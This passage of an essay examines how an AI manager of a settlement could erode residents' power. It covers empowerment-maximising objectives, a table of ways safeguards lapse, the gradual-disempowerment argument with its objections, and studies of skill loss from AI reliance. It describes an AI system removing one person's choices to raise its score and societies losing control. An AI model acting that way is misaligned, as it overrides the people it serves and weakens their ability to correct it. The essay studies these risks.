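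But a settlement has more than two people. Three residents with two options each give a total penalty of 1.5. If the manager takes away Nora's choice and gives each of the others a million options, the penalty falls to about 1, so the manager will do this. According to the 2026 paper, she is protected against gains to *k* others only if *k* is no more than 2ˣ − 1. With 159 other residents, *x* would have to be at least 7.3, and the manager would then give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful.

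Self-determination counts for very little on a measure of individual power. Suppose all 160 adults vote on the manager's objective, the others are equally likely to vote either way, and a coin settles ties. If Nora votes for an option rather than against it, its chance of winning rises from about 47 to 53 percent. By the 2005 definition, this gives her about 0.003 bits, while a reliable choice between two colours for her front door gives her 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also measure the power of groups. The residents acting together would then have 1 bit over the objective, but somebody would have to decide how to weigh a group's power against that of its members.

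An empowering manager would probably refund the joining fee, let residents refuse more moves and pay for a wider range of projects. It would give Nora more choices than she has now, but it might never hold a vote and could leave the trust in control of everything else.

### How a line can wear away

Any of these proposals can fail years after a community adopts it, without anyone repealing it.

| Proposal | What people must still be able to do | How it could lapse |
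|---|---|---|
| General rules | Understand the rules and notice a breach | The rules grow until only the manager can follow them |
| A framework of communities | Afford to leave, and run a community of their own | Every community comes to depend on the same manager |
| Reserved decisions | Make those decisions competently | Members approve whatever the manager drafts |
| Revocable permission | Win a vote and cope without the manager | Nobody dares to switch it off |
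| Empowerment as the objective | Check how the manager counts their options | It counts options that nobody knows how to use |

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that whole societies could lose control in this way even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. In outline, the argument is this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
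2. Competition will push firms and governments to replace much of that work and thought with AI.
3. Systems that need people less will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to correct them.
4. Losses in one area will cause losses in others, as when companies use wealth from AI to influence the law.
5. Therefore people could permanently lose their influence over the systems they live under.

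The first premise draws on American data. Consumers account for about 70 percent of the country's spending, and workers have received around 60 percent of national income for more than a century. The settlement illustrates the third premise. If ten residents leave now, the common fund loses 6 percent of its income. Suppose the trust leases a field to a data centre for ten times what all the residents pay, and adds that money to the fund. Losing the same ten residents would then reduce the fund's income by less than 1 percent, so nobody would worry if they threatened to leave.

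Countries that live on oil revenue are a rough test of whether governments neglect people whose money they don't need. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over much longer periods, found no such effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The third premise may therefore describe a tendency that strong institutions can counteract.

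Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this kind of scenario treats technology as the main actor, that the feedback in it only makes matters worse, and that people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks they would notice, organise and fight back, so more futures are possible than the argument allows. The couriers who went on strike against their apps are evidence for his view. But they could stop the deliveries only because the companies needed riders, and according to the second premise, this kind of need will shrink.

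*How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses giving AI agents a form of legal personhood, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues claim that even if people can still vote, a state that taxes AI profits instead of wages would have little reason to give their votes much influence. *How to Count AIs* seems right that people will keep these powers in law, but it needs a further argument that they will still be able to use them.

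*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence or a temporary loss of control is not enough. By this definition, a settlement that relies on its AI manager for everything is not permanently disempowered if the residents could take over next month and manage tolerably well. Their ability to do so depends partly on which skills they have kept.

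### Skills that people stop using

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control through a series of small, sensible decisions until they lack the skills to take it back. Sociologists of work raised a related worry long before AI. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) draws on a tradition that holds that machines separate planning a job from carrying it out, and that the loss of skill gives management more control. It also notes that new machines can create demand for new skills.

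Recent studies have begun to measure the loss. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, so a few months of using AI may have weakened a skill built up over years. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

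Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about people who are still learning. In a study of nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of the students an AI chatbot for mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot got 48 percent higher marks in practice than students who never had one, but 17 percent lower marks in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice marks by 127 percent and largely avoided the later loss.

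Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and did not finish the task significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code.

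None of these studies measured whether people forget how to chair a meeting or judge a budget. The Turkish result is probably the most relevant to the settlement, because children who grow up there would never have learned to run it. The result also suggests that the manager's design matters. A manager that showed residents how two budgets would turn out and asked them to choose might leave them more capable than one that sent them the better budget.

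Airlines have faced a similar problem for decades. In 2013 the United States Federal Aviation Administration urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. The settlement's residents could likewise run the common fund themselves for one month a year. If they wasted $4,000 through inexperience, that would be less than 1 percent of the year's $480,000. If the month went so badly that they asked the trust to switch the manager back on, they would at least have learned, while there was still time to practise, that they could no longer easily withdraw their permission.
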